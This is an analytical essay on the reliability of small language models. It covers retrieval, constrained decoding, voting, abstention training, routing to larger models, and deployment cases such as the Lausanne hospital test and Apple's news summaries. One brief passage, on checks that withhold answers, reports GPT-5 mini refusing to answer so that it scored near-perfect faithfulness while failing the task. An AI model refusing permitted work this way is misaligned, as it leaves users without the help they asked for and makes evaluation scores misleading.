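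*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes an assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar that runs offline on an Android device. In this case, retrieval did not help. The assistant searches 87 medical guidelines and passes the three best passages to a version of Gemma 4 with about 4 billion parameters. For 70% of test queries, at least one of the three passages was complete and specific. But on 312 clinical cases written by nurses in Kenya, the model's answers covered 27.9% of the key facts with retrieval and 32.8% without it. The model may already have learned much of this basic guidance. Ren also points out that a passage can be on the right topic without containing the particular facts the graders were looking for.

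Retrieval does not stop a model from adding unsupported claims. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) found that small reasoning models contradict or go beyond a supplied text more than larger ones do, and do so more in their reasoning than in their final answers. Two models of the same size can also differ greatly. Ren compared Gemma 4 with the older Gemma 3n, using the same prompt and passages. Gemma 3n covered more of the key facts (35.1%), but an automated judge marked 11 of its 312 answers as dangerous, compared with one of Gemma 4's. One of Gemma 3n's answers gave a tenth of the correct penicillin dose for syphilis. A second model confirmed about ten of the 11 errors and rejected the one against Gemma 4, but no clinician has reviewed these judgements. Ren chose Gemma 4 because it was about twice as faithful to its sources.

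Developers can also avoid search by giving the model one fixed document. *The Big Ones Scare Me* quotes the company Pleias on two such systems, a legal assistant for networks of survivors of wartime sexual violence and a question-answering tool for Senegal's primary-school curriculum. Both use models with under 2 billion parameters on a Raspberry Pi, a very cheap computer. Using a fixed document removes search errors, but the model can still misread the document or answer a question that the document doesn't cover. *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* (2026) found that small models with good retrieval came close to larger ones on answers that cite a source, but less so on tasks that need complex reasoning.

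### Restricting what the model can write

A small model asked for a category or a tool call may invent a category or misspell the name of a field. Constrained decoding prevents both errors. The developer supplies a list of permitted categories, or a schema that specifies the fields an output must contain and the type of value in each. Each time the model chooses a token, the software blocks every token that would violate the list or schema.

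This would have prevented the tool calls in which Böckeler's models wrote "file.path" instead of "filePath". It would not have helped Lewis, whose agent recorded his hours under the wrong project, because that project was a valid choice.

Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five models on 14 tasks, such as extracting the details from a receipt. With one constrained decoding program, XGrammar, every output was valid, and most of the content was right too:

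| Model | Valid without restriction | Correct content without restriction | Correct content with restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 92.9% | 87.1% | 94.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 78.6% | 77.1% | 98.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.6% | 77.7% | 99.1% |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 92.9% | 92.9% | 100% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With only 14 tasks, each invalid output lowers the first figure by 7 percentage points, so the differences between models come from one to three failures each. A schema completely fixes many of these failures, such as writing a price as text instead of a number.

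The remaining errors were in the content. One task required the model to search the web and then send an email. Qwen 3 0.6B only searched, and the schema accepted this because it required only one tool call. Llama 3.2 1B made both calls and got full marks, but the body of its email was just the numbers 1 to 5.

Enforcing a schema can also make a model's answers worse. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) had Qwen 2.5 1.5B turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. Every entry was valid whether the prompt described the format or constrained decoding enforced it, but the share of correct entries fell from 91.5% with the description to 48% with enforcement. Nearly all the new errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting, which a calendar program would accept.

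In Ray's main test, three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters answered questions in arithmetic, logic and similar subjects:

| Result | Format described in the prompt | Format enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and correct | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid but wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |
| Invalid | 38.5% | almost none |

The number of correct, usable answers hardly changed, but software could no longer reject any wrong answers for bad formatting. The share of valid answers that were correct fell from about 20% to 11%.

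Enforcing the schema made SmolLM2 1.7B more accurate but lowered Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy by about 15 percentage points. Ray suggests that a strict format leaves a small model no room to work out an answer. That would explain why Chavan, whose tasks mostly involved copying information into the right fields, found only gains. Ray recommends letting the model reason freely and applying the schema afterwards. This kept accuracy at 91.5% in the calendar test, but only because software repackaged entries that were already valid. The result therefore doesn't show how well a small model would turn its own free-form reasoning into a correct entry.

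Where the output should match the input exactly, a developer can use ordinary code instead of the model to copy the text. Microsoft (2026) describes a system in which code first copies every known field, such as the severity of an incident, from the source record, and the model then fills in only the fields that require judgement. An automatic test can confirm that each copied field is identical to the original. If a model of any size wrote these fields, an exact match would not be guaranteed.

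### Taking a vote

Repeating a request and taking the most common answer removes errors that occur at random. If a model is right 90% of the time and its runs are independent, the chance that at least two out of three are right is:

- 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

Voting therefore cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites an experiment in which voting raised a model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, by 17.9 percentage points without further training.

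Taking a majority vote over three runs doesn't reduce errors if all three make the same mistakes, as with an invoice model that always misreads handwriting. If each run is wrong 10% of the time and the errors are independent, voting lowers the error rate to 2.8%. If the three answers are identical on half of all questions and independent on the rest, the error rate is half of 10% plus half of 2.8%, or 6.4%.

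Voting can even lower accuracy. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. A vote among 64 runs will almost always choose that wrong answer. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that on most of the hard science problems it tested with small models, a vote among 64 answers was less likely to be right than a single answer. The researchers also tried two ways of using only a few samples to decide which problems to vote on, but neither prevented the losses.

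Agreement among a model's answers is a weaker sign that they are correct when the model reasons first. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same models with reasoning switched on and off, using nearly 75,000 answers. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when the model had reasoned. Althoubi also tested more elaborate ways of choosing among the answers, in 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark, and none was reliably better than a simple majority vote.

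Different models make many of the same mistakes too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Some of this gap may come from weaker models outvoting the best one. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting does not show which one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models share more errors if they come from the same developer or are both highly accurate.

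### A million steps without an error

Under the right conditions, voting can make a cheap model very reliable. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used it to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1), and any wrong move counted as failure.

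The model received a separate request for every move. Each prompt contained the strategy for the whole puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model replied with the next move and the resulting position, which the software put into the next prompt. Because the model never saw a long record of its own work, it couldn't copy its earlier mistakes the way models did in Sinha and colleagues' adding task.

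For each move, the software kept collecting replies until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If the model gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong one, the chance that the right answer gains a lead of k votes first is:

- pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

These are the results for a model that gets one move in 1,000 wrong, roughly the rate that the researchers observed in short replies:

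| Lead required | Errors per move | Chance of solving the whole puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no vote) | 1 in 1,000 | practically zero |
| 2 | about 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | about 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

The lead required rises only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so making a task much longer adds few votes per step.

The software also discarded any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or had formatting errors, and asked again. Accuracy fell to around 90% in replies longer than about 700 tokens. Long and badly formatted replies were also more likely to go wrong on the same moves, and voting cannot fix such shared errors. Constrained decoding would have removed part of this warning sign, because it forces a reply into the correct format even when the reasoning is confused.

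Meyerson and colleagues chose their model by estimating the cost of the whole run. On single moves, some cheap models that don't reason made about as few errors as more advanced reasoning models, and a few extra votes cost far less than a million calls to an expensive model. Even an error-free reasoning model would have cost more than GPT-4.1 mini, the hosted model they used. They estimated that gpt-oss-20b, an open model that can run on a good laptop, would be the cheapest, but they rejected it because the company hosting it had a less reliable service than OpenAI.

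The system made no errors. Nearly all moves needed only a few votes, though one took 18 rounds. In an earlier test of 10,000 moves, the researchers ran the model twice and found no move that it got wrong both times, so its errors were close to independent.

This result depends heavily on the puzzle. The prompt contained a complete strategy, every step was the same small job, and each had one right answer that software could compare letter by letter. The researchers could also work out every correct move beforehand, which let them measure the error rate and decide how large a lead to require. A short conventional program can solve the same puzzle perfectly. Meyerson and colleagues say they tested only the execution of a known plan and left planning to future work.

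Most office work lacks these features. An agent that handles customer complaints has no fixed list of steps, and two good replies to a customer will rarely be identical. The method also works only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one at every step. If there is even one step that the model usually gets wrong, voting makes failure almost certain. The result is therefore good evidence that a cheap model can be dependable on long tasks that people have already broken into simple, uniform pieces, but it provides little evidence about tasks where finding those pieces is the hard part.

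### Checks that withhold answers

A check after the model has answered can correct a mistake or hold the answer back for a person to review, and in practice many checks only hold answers back. InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* compares six layers of checking on a system that extracts records. Voting and self-correction, in which a model reviews its own answer, only withheld doubtful records, without recovering any accuracy. Replacing the model's output with a lookup by ordinary software helped more. The first extraction step also limited what the whole system could deliver, because later checks can't restore information the model never extracted.

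The article recommends tracking yield. Yield here means the share of all records that a system delivers instead of withholding. A stricter check usually makes the delivered records more accurate but lowers the yield. For a model that is right 90% of the time with independent errors, and assuming in the worst case that all wrong answers match:

| Rule for delivering a record | Yield | Correct among delivered records |
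|---|---|---|
| Accept a single run | 100% | 90% |
| Take the majority of three runs | 100% | 97.2% |
| Accept only if two runs agree | 82% | 98.8% |
| Accept only if three runs agree | 73% | 99.9% |

Requiring three runs to agree makes nearly every delivered record correct, but a person has to handle 27% of the records, most of which the model would have got right on a single run. If the model makes the same mistakes each time, all four rules deliver every record, and 10% are wrong.

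Counting errors only among the answers a system delivers can make a useless system look perfect. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) reports a test in which OpenAI's GPT-5 mini had to find facts in long texts. When the prompt warned it not to make anything up, it refused to answer, and so scored almost perfectly for faithfulness in the same conditions in which it failed to find the facts.

The checker can be another language model, but it may miss the same errors as the first. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that models acting as judges often make the same mistakes, and that judges from different companies shared mistakes about as much as judges from the same company. Choosing a checker from another developer may therefore help less than the results on shared errors in multiple-choice tests suggest. Ordinary software has different weaknesses from a language model. It can check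 whether the items on an invoice add up to the total, for example, but it cannot identify which number the model misread.

### Training a model to decline

Instead of filtering answers afterwards, developers can train the model itself to abstain. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, did this with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point. The researchers varied the reward r for "I don't know". As with penalties for wrong answers on a test, answering pays only if the chance q of being right is above a threshold:

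- q > (1 + r) / 2

They trained IBM's Granite 3.3, with 2 billion parameters, and Qwen 3 4B on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. Each cell shows the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions:

| Reward for declining | Answering pays above | Granite 3.3 2B | Qwen 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | n/a | 45 / 49 / 7 | 65 / 27 / 7 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
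| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

The results largely follow the formula. Each question had four possible answers, so a random guess had a 25% chance of being right. At a reward of −0.5, neither model ever declined. At 0.3, Granite declined everything, which is the best policy for a model that can't identify any questions it is more than 65% likely to answer correctly.

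At the highest reward, Qwen's wrong answers fell from 27% to 10%, but its right answers also fell by 17 points, so its net score (right minus wrong answers) stayed at 38. Training Qwen this way is worthwhile for a company only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. Granite's net score rose from −4 before training to 9 at a reward of 0, though it then answered only about a fifth of the questions.

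Jha and colleagues conclude that larger models better tolerate a reward for abstaining. Their evidence is weak because the two models they compared come from different companies and the test had only about 100 questions, which leaves a margin of error of up to 10 points.

The method didn't work on open-ended mathematics problems. Before training, Granite almost never answered "I don't know", so there were hardly any abstentions to reward. After training, it solved 66% of the problems, got 34% wrong and declined none. In a second attempt, the researchers taught it to decline before applying the method, by replacing a random 30% of the answers in its training examples with "I don't know". That version solved only 35% and got 26% wrong. Compared with the model that never declined, it lost about four right answers for each error it avoided.

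### Passing hard cases to a larger model

A small model can also handle the easy requests and leave the hard ones to a large model. If the small model tries every request first and the system passes on a share e of them, then:

- average cost per request = cost of small model + e × cost of large model

A developer can instead use a separate router, a program that chooses a model before either one answers. The small model then handles only a share 1 − e of the requests, and the router adds its cost to each request.

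The saving depends on how well the system recognises the small model's mistakes. Suppose the small model is right 80% of the time, and the large one is always right but costs 20 times as much, which is in the middle of the range that Belcak and colleagues give:

| How the system chooses | Passed on | Errors remaining | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never passes anything on | 0% | 20% | 1 |
| Passes on 90% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones | 26% | 2% | 6.2 |
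| Passes on 50% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones | 34% | 10% | 7.8 |
| Passes on requests at random | 90% | 2% | 19 |
| Uses only the large model | 100% | 0% | 20 |

If the system is good at recognizing which requests to pass to the large model, the company gets an error rate of 2% for less than a third of the large model's cost. If the system chose at random, it would have to pass on 90% of requests to reach the same error rate, and the company would save almost nothing.

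Liu and colleagues measured a closely related choice in their work on search. They trained a probe, a small program that estimates how likely a model is to answer a search query correctly from memory. They then let each model skip the search for the queries it was most confident about, and recorded how far its HotpotQA score fell:

| Searches skipped | Qwen 3 32B | Qwen 3 1.7B (two versions) |
|---|---|---|
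| 1% | less than 0.1 points | 0.8 to 1.9 points |
| 5% | 0.3 points | 4.8 to 9.0 points |
| 10% | 0.6 points | 14.5 to 15.0 points |
| 20% | 5.2 points | 18.0 to 22.0 points |

Both versions of the small model had learned to search every time. The probes were well calibrated, but the small model had little dependable knowledge for them to detect. Questions often need several searches, so one wrong answer from memory could also spoil the rest of the work. Liu and colleagues conclude that small models should always search.

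This is only indirect evidence about routing, since the alternative was a search rather than a larger model. But it suggests that a router would save little on factual questions, because the small model could safely answer so few of them. A narrow job such as reading invoices might have many more easy cases.

The larger model doesn't have to be the largest available. When Ren tested models without retrieval on the Kenyan cases, coverage of the key facts rose from 27% at 2 billion parameters to about 47% at around 30 billion, but a 397-billion-parameter model did no better. Harmful answers fell from 16% at the assistant's own size to between 6% and 9% at 26 to 33 billion parameters. A hospital could therefore pass difficult questions to a medium-sized model on its own server. The clinics in Zanzibar can't rely on this because they often have no connection to a server.

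## What deployments show about the main obstacle

All these safeguards require money or labour, so a small model's errors rule it out only where handling them costs more than the model saves. That depends on the job and on whether anyone checks the output before it takes effect.

### What an error costs

In an invented example, a small model costs $0.001 per task and is right 95% of the time, while a large one costs $0.05 and is right 99% of the time. If every error goes undetected and costs E dollars, the average cost of a task is:

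- small model: 0.001 + 0.05 × E
- large model: 0.05 + 0.01 × E

The two models cost the same overall when E is 0.049 / 0.04, or about $1.23. Above that, the large model is cheaper overall even though it costs 50 times as much to run.

| Cost of an undetected error | Small model, per task | Large model, per task |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $0.006 | $0.051 |
| $1 | $0.051 | $0.060 |
| $10 | $0.501 | $0.150 |
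| $100 | $5.001 | $1.050 |

A wrong label on a holiday photo probably costs less than $1.23, but a wrong payment usually costs much more.

Making the small model cheaper would barely help, because even a free one would raise the break-even point only to $1.25. Raising its accuracy to 98% would move the point to $4.90, and at 99% the small model would be cheaper no matter how much an error cost. Cutting the large model's price would lower the break-even point. At $0.005 per task, the large model would be the better choice for any error costing more than $0.10.

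Now suppose a clerk paid $30 an hour checks every result. Each check takes one minute ($0.50), each correction takes four more ($2), and the clerk misses nothing. A task then costs about $0.60 with the small model and $0.57 with the large one, and nearly all of that is wages. The cheapest arrangement depends on what an undetected error would cost:

- below $1.23, the small model without checking
- from $1.23 to $52, the large model without checking
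- above $52, the large model with checking

The small model with checking is never the cheapest option in this example because the clerk has to correct more of its results. When errors are expensive, it could become the cheapest if a correction cost less than $1.23. Software that picks out doubtful results for the clerk would also change these figures.

### Assistants and unattended systems

Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent needs to be more reliable the more it does on its own. Coding assistants became popular despite their mistakes because a programmer reviews the code before using it. A customer service chatbot has no such reviewer, so its mistakes reach the customer. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may therefore be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

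A simple calculation shows how many errors an assistant's user can tolerate. If the user checks every result and redoes the wrong ones from scratch, the assistant saves time as long as:

- error rate < 1 − (time to check a result / time to do the task by hand)

If an invoice takes five minutes by hand and one minute to check, the assistant saves time as long as its error rate is below 80%. Each invoice takes an average of 1.25 minutes at a 5% error rate and 1.05 minutes at 1%, so the user would hardly notice the difference. For a legal memo that takes five hours to write and four to check, the limit drops to 20%.

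When no one reviews a system's output, all of its mistakes take effect. A system that handles 10,000 tasks a day makes 500 mistakes at a 5% error rate and 100 at 1%. A small model can therefore be nearly as good as a large one in an assistant whose work a person checks, but much worse in an unattended system.

### What users and builders report

Two large studies asked people about their problems with AI, though neither separates small models from large ones. In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude website account to be interviewed by a version of Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part over one week. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026), 26.7% of them raised unreliability, a category that includes false statements, fake citations and the burden of checking answers. It was the most common concern, ahead of jobs and the economy (22.3%)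 and the loss of human autonomy (21.9%).

Unreliability was the most common concern, but not necessarily the most important one. People named 2.3 concerns on average, and many who mentioned unreliability were more worried about something else. Concern about jobs was the best predictor of a person's overall attitude to AI. Nearly half of the lawyers had experienced unreliability themselves, yet lawyers also reported the highest rates of actual benefit from using AI to make decisions.

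The sample consists of active Claude users, so it leaves out people who gave up on AI because of its errors. Anthropic also asked how AI might develop in ways that conflicted with people's values, which differs from asking why they had rejected a product.

Between April and November 2025, for *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners who build agents. They concentrated on the 86 survey responses about agents already in use or in a pilot, and concluded that reliability was the biggest challenge in development. Their main figure is that 38% of practitioners gave top priority to "core technical performance", compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. Core technical performance also includes scalability, so fewer than 38% may have had reliability in mind.

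The survey respondents came largely from the researchers' professional networks and from events about AI agents, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. Because the study covers only agents that reached users, it cannot show what stopped the projects that failed. Unreliable models did not prevent the teams in the study from deploying agents, but the teams restricted what the agents could do on their own. In the survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% of teams relied on people to evaluate the output. Some interviewed teams let their agents read data but not change it.

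The interviews also suggest why few of these teams chose small models. Seventeen of the 20 used closed models, usually the most capable available. They tried the top models and chose by results, because running costs were negligible compared with the wages of the doctors or engineers whose time the agents saved. The other three used open models, for reasons such as a very high volume of work or rules against sharing data. One team sent simple subtasks to smaller models to save money, but most of the others had little to gain from a cheaper model, even a perfectly reliable one.

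*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a later study of people who build software-engineering agents, identified six challenges, including untrustworthy evaluation results and agents that behave differently after a model update. Both make it hard to know whether an agent still works, whatever the size of its model. Fifteen of the 20 people interviewed worked for large technology companies, so smaller firms may have other problems.

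### Six small models in a Swiss hospital

Hospitals have strong reasons to use small models, because privacy rules often prevent them from sending patient records to an outside company and few can afford the hardware for a large model. Xu, Pythoud and colleagues (2026), in *"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital*, tested six open models with 8 to 24 billion parameters on real French-language records at Lausanne University Hospital. The models ran on the hospital's own server, which had three older graphics cards. They received instructions but no examples, search tools or further training.

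| Task | Material | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Find two planted sentences and combine them | 500 discharge letters, half with the sentences | 99.6% found |
| Find names, dates and other identifying details | 3,687 records | F1 of 0.34 |
| Find side effects of cancer immunotherapy | 400 discharge letters | F1 of 0.35 |
| Translate from French into English | 20 discharge letters | no hallucinations |
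| Summarise for doctors | 40 discharge letters | overlap score of 0.17 |
| Rewrite for patients | 14 discharge letters | no model consistently satisfactory |
| Suggest diagnoses and treatments | 10 neurology cases | no model satisfactory |

F1 combines the share of real items a model finds with the share of its findings that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The overlap score, also out of 1, measures how many of a reference text's words and phrases appear in the summary, with a penalty for excessive length. It is crude because a good summary can use different words.

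The models did well only at finding the planted sentences and, in some cases, at translation. Clinicians found invented information in none of Mistral Small's 20 translations, in one each by Llama 3.1 8B and Falcon3 10B, and in two each by Phi4 14B and Meditron3 8B. Even a perfect record on 20 letters is compatible with a true rate of invented information of up to 14%. The sixth model, a version of Phi4 with extra medical training, invented information in 11 of the 20. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the extra training, which left the model cutting off its output after about 1,000 tokens, so its failure is poor evidence about small models in general.

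Small size doesn't explain the poor results on identifying details either. RoBERTa, a much older type of language model and far smaller than any of the six, scored 0.94 on the same task after the hospital trained it on about 3,000 of its own annotated documents. Five of the six models scored zero on patients' names, possibly because they gave their answers in the wrong form. RoBERTa's score supports Belcak and colleagues' recommendation to train a small model for one narrow job.

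Performance was the obstacle for most of these tasks, mainly because accuracy was low. The researchers didn't measure whether the models gave the same answers on repeated runs or flagged their mistakes. They also didn't test a large model, so some of the tasks may have been too hard for any model without examples or further training. The six models mostly date from 2024 and early 2025, and other open models may do better. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models in Medical French* (2026) found that 15 open models scored from 36% to 81% on 77 medical questions.

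### Apple's news summaries

In January 2025 Apple suspended the iPhone's AI summaries of notifications from news and entertainment apps. The BBC had complained a month earlier about a summary of its headlines that falsely said a murder suspect had shot himself. The summaries probably came from a model with about 3 billion parameters that runs on the phone, since Apple said in 2024 that it had adapted this model to summarise notifications.

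Unreliability was clearly the main obstacle in this case. Nobody checked the summaries before they appeared under a news organisation's name, and a single false one could damage that organisation's reputation. Apple kept the summaries for other apps, where a mistake usually did less harm. The case doesn't show that the model's small size caused the errors, because Apple had no larger model doing the same job for comparison.

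### The claim that small models can do most jobs

*Smaller, cheaper AI can do most jobs. Do employers need LLMs?* (Dunham, July 2026) reports a finding that small models on a laptop or phone can handle 88.7% of everyday chat and reasoning tasks. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) got this figure in *Intelligence per Watt* by testing more than 20 models on about a million queries, half of them real chat messages and most of the rest reasoning questions.

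A query counts towards the 88.7% if at least one of the models answered it correctly. No single model came close to that figure:

| Model | Queries answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | 49.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.5% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 60.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71.4% |
| Best of all the local models for each query | 88.7% |

The last row resembles pass@k, with different models instead of repeated attempts. A user would need to know in advance which model would be right to get that result. The best single model, GPT-OSS-120B, counted as small only because it has fewer than 20 billion active parameters, and it is too large for an ordinary laptop.

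Choosing a model for each type of job is more realistic than choosing one for each query. Sinha, Jain and Chadha (2025) compared ten small open models in *Are Small Language Models Ready to Compete with Large Language Models* and found that none did well at everything. When they matched the model and prompt style to the job, the best small models could outperform GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Results also depended heavily on the type of query. The best single model succeeded on 88.9% of chat messages but only 64.9% of the main set of reasoning questions. For chat, success meant that a language model judged the answer at least as good as that of Qwen3-235B, a much larger open model. The contrast was clearest in architecture and engineering, where about 99% of chat messages but only about 41% of reasoning questions were answered successfully by at least one local model. On about 95% of the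 hardest reasoning questions, every local model failed, so the obstacle there is a lack of ability.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues also simulated a router that gives each query to one of four small models or to Qwen3-235B. A router that chose correctly 80% of the time cut costs by 59% without lowering answer quality. But the simulation sends every misrouted query to the large model, so mistakes only raise costs, whereas a real router's mistakes would sometimes cause wrong answers.

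The study is good evidence that small models can handle much everyday chat, at least for single questions without tools or a long conversation. It didn't test whether companies could depend on them, and it doesn't explain why companies choose larger models.

Dunham's interviews offer some explanations. Stacey Harris of the research firm Sapient Insights Group said that small models don't come up in her conversations with most organisations. David Nicholson of the technology advisory firm The Futurum Group said that executives choose a supplier they already trust, such as Microsoft or Google, because they fear making a costly mistake. He estimated that running small models locally could cut the cost of generating output by about 80%, but said almost no large organisation is set up to choose a model task by task. Fear of a costly mistake may partly reflect doubts about reliability. The other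 explanations, habit and lack of awareness, would apply even if small models made no errors.

### Offline assistants on a Raspberry Pi

The French company Pleias has built legal and school assistants in which most of the models have fewer than 500 million parameters. They run in places where cloud services are "not an option", according to the company's account in *The Big Ones Scare Me*. Pleias worked on the legal assistant with two humanitarian organisations, Bibliothèques Sans Frontières and the Dr. Denis Mukwege Foundation. GENCI, France's national high-performance computing agency, reports that by September 2025 experts helping victims of sexual violence in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Ukraine were using Pleias models in this way.

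Pleias warned in *Even Small Reasoners Should Quote Their Sources* (2025) that models with 125 to 500 million parameters are more likely to hallucinate and, without specialised training, are too inaccurate for the most common uses. The company therefore trained its models to work from supplied documents and quote them. An expert can check a quotation against the original much faster than she could research the legal question herself, so she can tolerate more errors than someone who relies on the answer alone.

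The deciding factor in this case was the lack of a connection. It ruled out a hosted model, so the realistic alternative was to search the documents by hand. Reliability determined how the assistant was designed and how narrow its job was. People use the assistant, but that does not show that its error rate is low, and a wrong answer about a victim's legal position could do serious harm.

### Other obstacles

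Integration with existing software is one of the main alternatives to reliability as the chief obstacle to deployment. In the interviews by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, five of the 20 teams had to limit what an agent did, or where they used it, because of older systems and their security and compliance requirements. The same number reported that errors became more common as tasks grew more complex. Seven teams lacked adequate tests and relied on expert review while they built their own. The researchers treat all three as reliability problems, but a more accurate model would directly fix only the increase in errors on complex tasks.

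Integration can be harder with a small model if a company has to train it. Fourteen of the 20 teams used models without further training, partly because they would have to repeat the training whenever they changed models. This retraining is a practical drawback of the specialised small models that did well in the Lausanne test, but it matters less for a stable task, where a company can keep the same model for years.

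Security concerns can favour either kind of model. Lausanne's hospital could not send patient data to an outside service, so it considered only models it could run itself. One of the interviewed teams also handled medical records, but used a hosted model under a contract that forbids the provider from training on the records. About 69% of the agents in the survey retrieved confidential data, so such agreements are apparently enough for many companies. Those companies don't need to accept a small model's lower accuracy for the sake of privacy.

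Small models can respond quickly, but speed is seldom decisive. Of the surveyed agents, 66% could take minutes or longer, and only five of the 20 interviewed teams needed real-time responses. Three of the four teams with strict time limits had trained their own versions of models. This suggests that small specialised models may have an advantage in jobs such as telephone conversations, although four teams are too few to establish a pattern.

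The price of large models may matter more than any of these. When a large model gets cheaper, it becomes the better choice for more kinds of work, as in the break-even calculation, even if the small model's reliability stays the same. *The Big Ones Scare Me* describes Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 as cheap enough that it might compete with open models companies run themselves. French-Owen's tenfold saving on his daily news page came from a cheap hosted model, not one on his own computer.

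The price of large models could also rise. Nicholson told Dunham that suppliers have not yet passed on the models' true cost. Brian Kropp of the consultancy Heidrick & Struggles said that companies were spending more on tokens and that finance chiefs had begun to ask what they were getting for it. He added that a company tied to one supplier could face much higher prices later. If prices rose, more companies would have a reason to try small models, and more would learn whether the errors cost more than the models save.
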